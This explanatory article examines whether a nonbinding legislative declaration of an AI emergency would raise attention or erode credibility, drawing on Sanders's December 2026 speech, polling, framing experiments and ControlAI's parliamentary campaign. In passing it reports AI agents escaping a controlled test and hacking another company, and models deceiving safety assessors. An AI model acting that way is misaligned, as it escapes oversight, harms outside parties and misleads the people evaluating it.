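# Would a nonbinding AI emergency declaration help or devalue later ones?

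## What a nonbinding AI emergency declaration is

A nonbinding AI emergency declaration is a vote or resolution in which a legislature calls advanced artificial intelligence (AI) an emergency but creates no legal power, duty or spending. A statutory emergency, by contrast, is declared by an official, usually a president, governor or minister, under a law that gives that official specified extra powers. People use "declare" for both, and also for statements on which no legislature has voted.

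In a recent case, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the United States Senate on 2 December 2026 that in his view AI "is a national emergency" and that Congress had to act at once. He wanted legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. His reasons included lost jobs, lost privacy and the chance that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He also pointed to recent disruptions in banking, air travel and email, which he thought might be the start of worse breakdowns, but conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced. Giella puts the speech on a Tuesday, but 2 December was a Wednesday, the day given in the Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

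The timing of the speech was probably deliberate, or at least convenient. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders spoke after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company was halting development of its most advanced models for fear that humans could lose control of the technology.

No law changed. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, noted that no vote followed the speech and that under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Sanders's own bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to bring it back in January, when a new Congress meets with Democratic majorities in both chambers. He has to start again in any case, because bills lapse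 when a Congress adjourns for the last time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) explains. (The service is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.)

Some coverage blurred whom Sanders was calling on to act. According to the subheading of The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, he called on Donald Trump to take action, but the words quoted below it are a demand on Congress. Sanders did say "Mr. President" in the speech, but senators use that phrase to address whoever is presiding over the chamber. He opened an earlier speech on AI, on 25 February, with the same words (Congressional Record, 2026).

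### Four acts that share a word

**A member's speech** requires no one else's agreement. It politically commits only the speaker, and its weight depends on who is speaking and who is listening. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) described the December text as a "political playbook" for the years before the 2028 presidential election. It is reasonable for a senator to write such a text, but it gives little information about what a majority of the Senate believes or would vote for.

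When members vote to adopt **a chamber's resolution**, it becomes the institution's position. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, adopted *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* by 9 votes to 0 on 10 June 2026. *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* calls on officials at all levels of government to learn about the existential risks of AI. It also calls for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) until there is a guarantee that it aligns with human values and well-being. Officials elsewhere can ignore both requests without breaking any law.

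A **local ordinance** is a law that applies within a city's or county's borders. In June 2026, Seattle's council unanimously passed both a resolution and an ordinance on data centres at the same sitting. According to Common Dreams' *'We're Not a Company Town'*, the resolution was for a study of data centres' effects, while the ordinance imposed a moratorium on new large ones. A company that wants to build a large data centre in Seattle can disregard the resolution, but the ordinance stops the permit for a year. Bloomington's mayor, Kerry Thomson, made the same distinction when she vetoed her city's later ban on superintelligence. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) quotes her as saying that passing a law "carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle".

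**A statutory emergency.** The legislature first passes a law that lists certain powers and names the official who can activate them by declaring an emergency. Because the powers come from that law, a president who called AI an emergency in a speech, without invoking any statute, would gain no more power than Sanders did.

A nonbinding AI emergency declaration is a type of resolution. It needs a majority vote, unlike a speech, but it does not change anyone's legal position the way an ordinance or a statutory emergency would.

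### Which resolutions can bind

The word "resolution" is confusing because the US Congress uses it for three kinds of text, one of which makes law. The table shows what effect a sentence such as "advanced AI is an emergency" could have in each, with a UK motion for comparison.

| Form | Who must agree | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple resolution (H.Res. or S.Res.) | One chamber | States that chamber's opinion. Cannot make law, but can settle the chamber's own rules and committees |
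| Concurrent resolution (H.Con.Res. or S.Con.Res.) | Both chambers | States the opinion of Congress. Cannot make law |
| Joint resolution (H.J.Res. or S.J.Res.) | Both chambers in identical form, then the president | Becomes law, as a bill does, except when it proposes a constitutional amendment |
| Motion in the UK Parliament | One House | States that House's opinion. Does not ordinarily change the law |

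A nonbinding emergency declaration in Congress would most naturally be a simple resolution expressing the "sense of the Senate" or "sense of the House", or a concurrent resolution expressing the "sense of Congress". Members seldom use a joint resolution to express an opinion because it generally needs the president's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016).

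A measure's form does not by itself determine whether it is binding. Members can insert a "sense of Congress" sentence into an ordinary bill that the president then signs into law, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the sentence still has no legal force. A joint resolution that only described AI as an emergency would presumably be much the same, since it would be a law that required nobody to do anything. Whether a declaration binds therefore depends on its operative words (who must or may do what, and with what money) as well as its form, which is shown by the letters before its number.

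A simple resolution cannot bind the public or the executive, but it can bind the chamber that passes it. The Congressional Research Service lists uses that include creating a select committee, funding committees and changing the chamber's rules. Suppose the Senate adopted a simple resolution that called AI an emergency in its first paragraph and set up a select committee on AI, with a budget, in its second. The first paragraph would be a nonbinding declaration, while the second would have real effects, though only inside the Senate.

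For half a century, Congress tried to make resolutions do more than this. Starting in 1932, it wrote clauses into statutes that let one or both chambers, and sometimes a single committee, cancel an executive decision without sending anything to the president. By the time the Supreme Court ruled against these "legislative vetoes" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), there were 295 of them in 195 statutes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Presentment of Resolutions*. The case concerned a resolution of one house, but the reasoning extends to concurrent resolutions. A Senate that had declared AI an emergency would therefore need a law, not another resolution, to overturn a federal agency's decision about AI.

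The Senate normally takes up "sense of" resolutions by unanimous consent, so one senator can block that route by objecting. This process works for uncontroversial resolutions, such as those congratulating a sports team, but a resolution calling AI an emergency would probably draw an objection. Its sponsors would then have to compete for floor time.

In the UK Parliament, the nearest equivalent is a motion, a proposal that a member puts to the House of Commons or the House of Lords. If the House agrees to it, the motion becomes a resolution and records the House's opinion. An Act of Parliament ordinarily needs the agreement of both Houses and royal assent, so a resolution of one House cannot create new powers over AI companies unless an existing Act gives the vote legal effect. Many votes to approve or reject regulations have legal effect for this reason. MPs can also table early day motions,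 which colleagues sign and the Commons hardly ever debates. A press release saying that MPs have "backed" something may refer only to those signatures.

### What legislatures have said about AI risk so far

Parliamentarians have already produced a fair number of texts on AI that bind nobody. They carry very different amounts of authority.

Emma Roddick of the Scottish National Party lodged a motion in the Scottish Parliament on 7 October 2024. In *Recognising the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Roddick (2024) cited warnings from people close to the technology that safety required regulation and limits on its use, and research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which AI models appeared to notice safety assessments and deceive the assessors. Twenty other members supported the motion, and the chamber debated it on 29 October. The Parliament's page for the motion shows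 no vote, so the motion is not a finding of the Scottish Parliament.

The UK and Canadian parliaments have also discussed the subject. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group, which campaigns against superintelligence, with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. This is the group's own assessment of its influence, which is a separate question from whether the debates and hearings took place.

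Two European assemblies have voted to adopt statements on AI. On 24 June 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which consists of members of national parliaments, adopted *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*. The text says that AI may be the most transformative revolution in human history. In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Most of it concerns AI in elections, public administration and the EU's own law-making. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the resolution also requests an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, similar to nuclear non-proliferation agreements. Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*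 describes the resolution as nonbinding.

Two more declarations came through the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of 183 national parliaments. About 200 MPs, parliamentary staff and experts met in Kuala Lumpur from 28 to 30 November 2025, and the MPs' final declaration called for global red lines on the use of AI, according to IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails*. The MPs who supported this conference text did not commit their parliaments. An IPU standing committee followed in Istanbul on 18 April 2026 with a motion, IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), in which members recognised risks that need "urgent, informed and sustained parliamentary engagement". The IPU has also counted parliamentary action on AI in 57 countries, but the count includes inquiries, working groups and policy discussions, so it doesn't show how many chambers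 have voted on AI risk.

Of the texts that members have voted on, Bloomington's is the most direct about catastrophe, and it comes from a body of nine people. The European resolutions have far more political weight, but they deal mainly with democracy and administration. Large assemblies may find it easier to agree on those subjects than on human extinction, though a handful of cases is not enough to establish that.

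None of these texts has "emergency" in its title. The IPU's account of Kuala Lumpur uses the word, but to describe the climate, which AI's energy demands could make worse. No chamber appears to have voted to call AI itself an emergency, but this is uncertain, because US state legislatures and local councils pass many resolutions that never reach the national press. If none has, there is no direct evidence of what such a vote does, and anyone deciding whether to support one has to reason from declarations on other subjects.

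### What supporters hope for and opponents fear

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen in a fast takeoff, a period of months or less in which AI capability rises far faster than institutions normally act. A fast takeoff could occur if AI repeatedly improved itself, a process that Dave Rollo, who wrote Bloomington's resolution, called an "intelligence explosion" in Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026). A legislature that usually takes a year or more to pass a law would have to act within weeks or rely on existing powers.

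Supporters hope that a declaration would draw attention from voters and from legislators who have not yet had to take a position. Rollo argued for his city's ordinance on the grounds that hundreds of cities adopting the same text would end up "forcing the topic" on lawmakers at higher levels (Indiana Public Media, *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). Supporters also hope to build a coalition, since a short nonbinding text is easier to sign than a bill, and members who have signed can find one another later. Andrea reports a group of more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which is roughly the kind of list supporters have in mind. Finally, supporters hope that a vote would prepare for later action. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal agencies monitor "sense of" provisions as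 a possible early signal that Congress will change the law, so officials might begin planning before any statute required it. Legislators might then enact a standby power, which can be used only once a stated condition is met.

Opponents fear performative compliance, meaning visible steps that look responsible but change little. A company might publish a new policy and an agency might form a working group, while legislators told their constituents that they had dealt with AI. Indiana Public Media reported that online critics of Bloomington's ordinance used the phrase "political theater". Opponents also fear partisan coding, in which voters come to see an issue as belonging to one party. Gioino presented Sanders's speech as a preview of what Democrats plan for 2027, and a Republican who shared Sanders's worries might hesitate to vote for a text that used his words. Finally, opponents fear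 a loss of credibility, meaning how likely an audience thinks it is that a declared emergency is real. If a legislature declared an emergency and the next two years passed without an obvious disaster, people might conclude that it had been a false alarm. Fewer people might then believe the legislature if it declared another emergency during a fast takeoff and asked for real powers.

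## Whether a declaration would add to public and legislative attention

Supporters who expect a declaration to raise attention are assuming three steps. First, journalists would report the vote, because it would be unusual for a legislature to call AI an emergency. People who saw the reports would then rank AI higher among their concerns. Finally, legislators would notice and give AI hearings, staff and debating time that would otherwise have gone to other subjects. Any of these steps could fail. The vote might make headlines for a day without changing anyone's priorities, or voters might come to care about AI while the legislature keeps its existing agenda.

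The reasoning comes from agenda-setting theory, which tries to explain why governments work on some problems and neglect others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent "streams": problems that people want government to deal with, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when the three come together in a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once because legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time. Legislators leave the rest to small groups of specialists until people start to see an issue differently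 and outsiders get involved.

In Kingdon's terms, a declaration adds mainly to the problem stream. It says that government should deal with AI but doesn't supply a policy, and it has to compete for attention with whatever else is happening that week. For example, *Communicating Climate Change* reports that newspaper coverage of the climate rose fairly steadily from 2014 to 2021, except for a large dip when the COVID-19 pandemic took up much of the limited space for news.

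Getting some coverage is probably the easiest of the three steps. No vote accompanied Sanders's speech, but the Hindustan Times in India and Yeni Şafak in Turkey both reported it. A senator who has run for president twice will get coverage more easily than a county council would.

### What the word "emergency" does to readers

Most of the experiments on emergency wording are about climate change. Feldman and Hart's *Upping the ante* (2021) tested whether news audiences respond differently to "climate emergency", "climate crisis" and "climate change". Participants saw invented Twitter posts that appeared to come from the Associated Press. Each post used one of the three terms and covered the effects of climate change, responses to it, or both. The sample was 2,333 people, according to the New Statesman (2021), so if the groups were about equal, nearly 800 people saw each term, which is enough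 to detect fairly small differences.

Feldman and Hart found that the term had no effect on fear, hope, belief that collective action could work, support for climate policy or intention to act politically. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) adds that "emergency" made the post seem slightly less credible and newsworthy. The subject of the post mattered more than the term. Feldman told the climate news site Grist that stories about people taking action tend to make readers hopeful, while stories about threats and political conflict can be "very immobilizing".

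Later, larger studies also give little evidence that stronger wording increases concern or willingness to act. *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) compared five terms in a survey of 5,137 US residents. Grist reported that about 70% said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", against 65% for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024) covers two experiments, one in 63 countries and one in the United States, with 6,132 participants in total. None of the ten terms tested changed how willing people were to act.

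Some earlier experiments had found that the word "crisis" backfired. In 2013, college students who read about a "climate crisis" were less concerned than those who read about "climate disruption". In Taiwan in 2020, the word put off people with a conservative outlook, according to Grist's account of the research. Feldman and Hart found neither effect. The word alone therefore seems most likely to have no effect, or a slightly negative one.

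It is hard to know how well this applies to AI, partly because the researchers explain their results differently. Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues think people respond less to unfamiliar terms, which would weaken the effect of "AI emergency". Feldman suggested to Grist that people might have stopped noticing "climate emergency" because it had become common. If she is right, "AI emergency" might have more effect while it is still new.

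A Senate vote to call AI an emergency also differs from the wording of a news post because it shows that a majority of senators were willing to put their names to the claim. The phrase "climate emergency" in a post shows only which wording an editor preferred, so the experiments are better evidence about the word than about the vote. They also tested only a single short exposure, and Feldman and Hart allow that repeated exposure over a long period could build support or make some audiences disengage.

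Nobody appears to have published an experiment on emergency wording about AI. The nearest evidence is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation. Before the event, the median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, was 50%. Afterwards it was 70%, and 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The respondents had chosen to attend and heard an extended argument, which few people would get from a report of a vote. Those who already knew more about the subject tended to change their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38).

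Emergency language can have political effects even if it doesn't persuade readers. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* lists worries that the language implies a deadline, that it could legitimise authoritarian measures, and that messages about catastrophe leave people feeling helpless. It also cites a study concluding that 300 local climate emergency declarations had not led to authoritarian measures. According to the study, councils had used the declarations to signal that they would consider climate in planning and policy, and the declarations had opened up discussion with social movements and businesses.

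There may also be a trade-off between getting attention and keeping it. The Center for Media at Risk (2026) summarises an experiment in which people read real climate headlines and opening sentences, either as published or rewritten to emphasise disaster or solutions. Both kinds of rewrite made people more inclined to read and share the articles, but readers remembered the solution versions more accurately.

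### How much attention is left to gain

One objection is that a declaration would add little because Americans are already worried about AI. Sanders himself cited polls showing how worried they are.

He told the Senate that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities, a figure that Giella attributes to Gallup. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of respondents were opposed, 48% strongly, in a survey from 2 to 18 March 2026, almost nine months before the speech. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found only 49% opposed in a survey that ended the same month, perhaps because the two pollsters offered different answer choices. Its next survey, of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, found 61% opposed. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data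 centers*, found that by October about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and even more opposed building them in their own communities. Giella reports that voters then approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November midterms.

Sanders also said 81% believe Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI. Neither the Hindustan Times nor Yeni Şafak names the pollster, and other polls with different questions give lower figures. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a six-day Reuters/Ipsos survey, ending on 5 October, in which 54% of registered voters said Congress had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all. Annenberg found that 68% thought government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Although the figures differ, most people want more from government. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing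 too fast* (2026) reports a September AP-NORC Center poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

Poll results about catastrophe vary much more. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) has the lowest figure in the table below, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest. The 63% comes from the research firm Public First's survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, as described in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

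| Poll | When (2026) | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, in Blaze Media | 13–15 September | Adults who see at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | Six days to 5 October | Registered voters who say AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
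| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October | Adults who see a "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Registered voters who say extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

These results are compatible, because a person who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it without calling it likely. Politico's figure is also easy to overstate, since 26 of its 63 percentage points come from people who chose "moderate" risk, and only 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Anyone who quotes one of these polls in a declaration should also quote the question.

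The Reuters/Ipsos figure is the best available test of whether a declaration would add less now that concern is high, because the same pollster found roughly the same share in August 2025. In the 14 months between the polls, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and AI researchers quit in public over their fears. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a September poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If all this news left the share of worried voters roughly unchanged, a nonbinding vote is unlikely to raise it much.

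Supporters may reply that people can worry about something without making it a priority. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, ranked other issues higher. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but people can call any number of things urgent without choosing among them, as they must when asked for their top two.

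Some evidence suggests that AI's rank among public priorities can change even if the level of worry doesn't. AI had risen more in importance over the previous year than any other issue Blue Rose tracked. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though still behind issues such as inflation and the economy. AI therefore has a lot of room to become a higher priority, but this evidence doesn't show that a declaration would make it one.

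The limited evidence on what caused these shifts suggests that people respond to what they can see. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI did not change. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and far fewer mentioned concern about AI itself. Many of the people who voted to restrict data centres may therefore have little interest in a declaration about losing control of AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a more important issue to the public. In a fast takeoff, waiting for a crisis might be too late, which is the best reason to seek attention early. But if a crisis is needed, there is reason to doubt that a vote with no visible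 consequences could make the public care more about AI.

### Whether legislators would follow

High public concern had produced little federal legislation by the midterms. CNA reported in October that Congress had failed to agree on guardrails and that members were expected to be away until after the election. Members had an electoral reason to act, since 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). The obstacles seem to have been disagreement in Congress, the calendar and a president who opposed slowing AI down, none of which a declaration would have removed.

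The election probably did more to open a policy window than a declaration could. From January, the new majorities can schedule hearings on AI without first declaring an emergency. Some members are already working on the subject, and Giella mentions several bills that would require emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced systems. A vote on a declaration could still help by making undecided members take a public position, but debating a nonbinding text would take up Senate floor time that its supporters could otherwise use for one of those bills. A declaration would likely draw more additional attention to AI in a state legislature or city council that has done nothing on the subject and might not otherwise discuss it.

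## Building a majority without making the issue one party's

A vote on a declaration shows legislators where their colleagues stand. A member who worries about superintelligence may assume that few others in the chamber do, and keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. A list of 40 supporters shows that member that others share the worry. ControlAI says a big part of its approach is building "common knowledge", so that people know that other people know about the risk.

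Voting in public also makes it awkward to change sides. A senator who voted in March to call AI an emergency would have to explain a vote against emergency legislation in September. But a nonbinding declaration is easier to support than a bill, so a vote for it is weaker evidence of what members will do once a company in their state objects.

Both effects depend on a record of which legislators supported the resolution. When the Senate adopts a resolution by unanimous consent, nobody records who favoured it and who merely didn't object, so sponsors who want a coalition need a roll-call vote or a long list of co-sponsors.

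### What ControlAI's signatures led to

ControlAI started approaching UK parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. Its staff briefed members individually and asked them to sign its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*, which says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that the UK should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, which CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* quotes. A Labour MP could therefore sign without contradicting the party, and a Conservative could sign to hold Labour to its promise.

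By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), whose authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and disclose the conflict of interest. About three staff members held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a total above 125 in July.

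The campaign calls its support cross-party. Its published list names 44 MPs, and the table shows how many were elected for each party in the 2024 general election.

| Party | MPs on ControlAI's list | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
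| Alliance | 1 | 1 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

The list of signatories is cross-party, but support is uneven. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 has signed, compared with about one in 40 Conservative MPs. More than a dozen Conservative peers have signed, but members of the Lords don't have to win elections. The list is therefore weak evidence that right-of-centre politicians who face voters will sign a statement about superintelligence.

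Several signatories later went further. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment, with ControlAI's input, to let ministers order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, argued for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026). In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This sequence doesn't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour, because the lawmakers who cared most were probably the most likely both to sign and to do more.

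The government has made AI a higher priority but has not given the campaign the law it wanted. In December 2025, the responsible department replied that existing rules already regulated AI, and in September 2026, the government declined to support Sobel's bill. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this one unlikely to get much further without government backing.

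Burnham did appoint an AI minister who attends cabinet. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The September letter had asked him to use that presidency to pursue an international agreement, so the campaign can claim some success. But he cited the AI Security Institute's warnings and said AI that improves itself was getting close. He also spoke just after a cyberattack on a government department that he said AI tools had enabled. He might well have made the same decision without the letter.

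Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is a better precedent for turning low-commitment signatures into law. The campaign, launched in 2005, persuaded 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, to sign an early day motion. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the launch, and the bill became the Climate Change Act 2008. lgonza acknowledges that the campaign also had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, so the motion was only part of the pressure.

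A coalition with members in several parties would be less exposed to a single bad election than one that relies on a single party. At its peak, the Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 Conservative MPs, around 37% of the parliamentary party. After the 2024 election, when the party won only 121 seats, the network had 49 MPs, about 40% of the party's total. It shrank because so many Conservatives lost their seats; the surviving members had mostly not abandoned the cause.

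ControlAI's Canadian statement goes further than its UK one, calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives, an independent, seven senators and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI puts its Canadian support at more than 30 lawmakers, though totals are hard to compare when one person signs for a whole party. The four elected Conservatives are more interesting than the total because they signed an explicit call for a ban. Canada's parliamentary hearings are still a long way from a treaty.

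### How voters use party cues

The danger for sponsors is that a declaration becomes identified with one party. Few people have time to study AI policy, so voters may judge a declaration by who proposes it.

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested this kind of shortcut in *Party over Policy* (2003). He gave liberal and conservative students a proposed welfare policy that was generous in one version and strict in another. When the students knew nothing about the parties' positions, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives preferred the strict one. Other students also read that one party's members of Congress supported the policy and the other party's opposed it. Those students largely followed their party, with liberals backing strict welfare if Democrats did and conservatives backing generous welfare if Republicans did.

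Cohen also found that the party's position changed how participants saw the policy's factual qualities and moral meaning. They denied that their party had influenced them, but expected other people, especially their opponents, to be influenced by theirs. If people responded to AI policy the same way, a Republican who disliked a Democratic declaration might sincerely believe they opposed it because the evidence of danger was poor, not because Democrats wrote it.

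The welfare experiment tested students rather than the whole electorate, and later research is less discouraging. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock found that substantial information about a policy influenced partisans at least as much as cues from their party did. But a nonbinding declaration contains very little policy. Someone who hears that "Senate Democrats have declared AI an emergency" learns which party acted but not what anyone would have to do.

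People can also react against the other party's cues. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared party messages in American news coverage of climate change with trends in public opinion. Messages from Democratic politicians were prominent in the coverage, and Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after those messages increased. They concluded that Republicans had partly been reacting against Democrats, not simply following their own leaders. The timing of opinion trends can't rule out every other cause. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats could turn Republican voters against the idea of an AI emergency just by talking about it more than anyone else.

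### The United States after the midterms

American voters were less divided by party over AI in 2025 than over climate change. Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who leaned towards each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Sponsors of a declaration would therefore start with voters who mostly agree across party lines.

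Both polls predate the 2026 campaign, so they are old for this subject. Neither pollster told respondents who was proposing the rules, the information that mattered most in Cohen's experiments. A sponsor could cheaply test the effect of that information by showing the same draft declaration to two random groups of Republicans, naming Sanders as its author to one group and a Republican senator to the other. If support were much lower in the first group, there would still be time to change the sponsor.

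Since the midterms, the Democratic Party is likely to be the main source of political messages about AI. With its new majorities, it will decide which bills get votes and which chief executives have to testify. Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, is expected to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, according to Gioino. Curi reports that Sanders's proposed ban is gaining support among rising progressives such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan. This helps put AI on the agenda, but it could also reproduce the pattern that Merkley and Stecula found in climate news.

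There is some support on the right. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Donald Trump, spoke back to back at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised the event. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* reported that Republicans on the programme included Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Bannon and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, had also backed an October 2025 letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Miotti adds that Vice President JD Vance told AI companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein".

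It would be an exaggeration to call Sanders and Bannon allies. Sanders's spokesperson said that they were not coordinating and did not want to appear together, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). They also disagree about what to do:

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Congress, by passing a law | The president, by executive action |
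| Main demand at home | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Curbs on AI companies, which he says must not get "carte blanche" |
| China | Negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping | Cut China off from American chips, laboratories and capital |

Their disagreement is the best argument for a nonbinding declaration in the United States. Legislators writing a bill have to choose between a treaty with China and a quarantine of it. With a declaration, they could state that losing control of advanced AI would threaten the country and leave that choice for later. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative writer shared nearly all of Sanders's fears but expected to disagree with him about solutions, and some Republican legislators may be in the same position.

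But agreement about the danger has limits too. "We're not doomers," Bannon told the assembly, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). He has no vote in Congress, and because he wants executive action, he has little reason to lobby for a congressional resolution. Sanders and Bannon both attack "oligarchs", so the word may put off fewer Republican voters than one might expect, though it is less likely to appeal to Republicans close to business.

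The September debate is a better guide to how Republicans might vote than Sanders's December speech, which didn't require any of them to take a position. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported guardrails but companies should police safety themselves. He told CNN that if Congress held "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China. Johnson could easily present a declaration as the first step towards such a session, even though it wouldn't regulate anything.

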